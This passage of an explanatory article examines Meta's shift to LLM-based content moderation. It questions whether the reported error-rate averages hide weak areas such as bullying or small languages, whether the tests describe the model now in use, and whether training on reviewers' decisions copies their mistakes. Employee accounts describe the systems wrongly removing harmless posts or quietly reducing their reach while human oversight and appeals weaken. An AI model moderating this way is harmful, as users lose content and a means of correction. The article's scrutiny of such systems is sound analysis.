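The averages could conceal worse results for bullying. If bullying accounted for 5% of the human reviewers' mistakes, the LLMs could make 50% more mistakes on bullying and 16% fewer on everything else, and still make 13% fewer overall. Meta's March results for individual areas suggest large differences between them. One system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another cut user reports of celebrity impersonation by 80%. Both improvements are far larger than the later averages, so other areas must have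 improved much less or become worse.

Bullying may be one of the weaker areas for Meta's LLMs. A system can check an impersonator's profile against the real celebrity's, but it may need months of messages between classmates to recognise their private joke. Meta has not disclosed whether its LLMs are given the same thread and account history as human reviewers.

The test results may not describe the model now in use. According to *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of the June Financial Times report, Meta had been using Google's Gemini and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta was already citing the 13% and 10% figures then, and in November it gave the same two numbers as the results of its "latest tests". Unless the old and new models performed identically, at least one of the two statements relied on results from another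 model or an earlier date.

Meta trains the LLMs on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder. An LLM trained this way can avoid the careless errors of a tired reviewer, but it will likely learn any mistake that reviewers made consistently, such as treating slang from one dialect as abuse. If Meta also used reviewers' decisions as the correct answers in its tests, the tests would not reveal those mistakes.

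#### What employees reported

In June, one insider complained that the LLMs were still removing harmless posts or quietly reducing their reach, and that oversight was too weak for such a fast rollout. The employees who spoke to the Guardian in November described similar problems. Harrison Dupré reports that one tried to contact colleagues about a problem and found that their teams no longer existed. Another said users now find it much harder to reach someone who can correct a mistake, especially in a nuanced case.

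These accounts come from a few people and include no error rates. Employees who fear for their jobs may also notice the LLMs' failures more readily than their successes. But they see individual cases that averages leave out, and they complain about nuance and languages other than English, areas where Meta has published no test results.

Meta's overall precision was about as high on Facebook in mid-2026 as before the change, and higher on Instagram, which doesn't suggest a general collapse. But a failure in a small language would barely change those figures. If a language accounted for 1% of removals and its precision fell from 91% to 50%, overall precision would drop by only about 0.4 percentage points.

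The appeals figures may also become less useful. If users find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected, as the employees report, Meta's count of restored content could fall while its mistakes increase.
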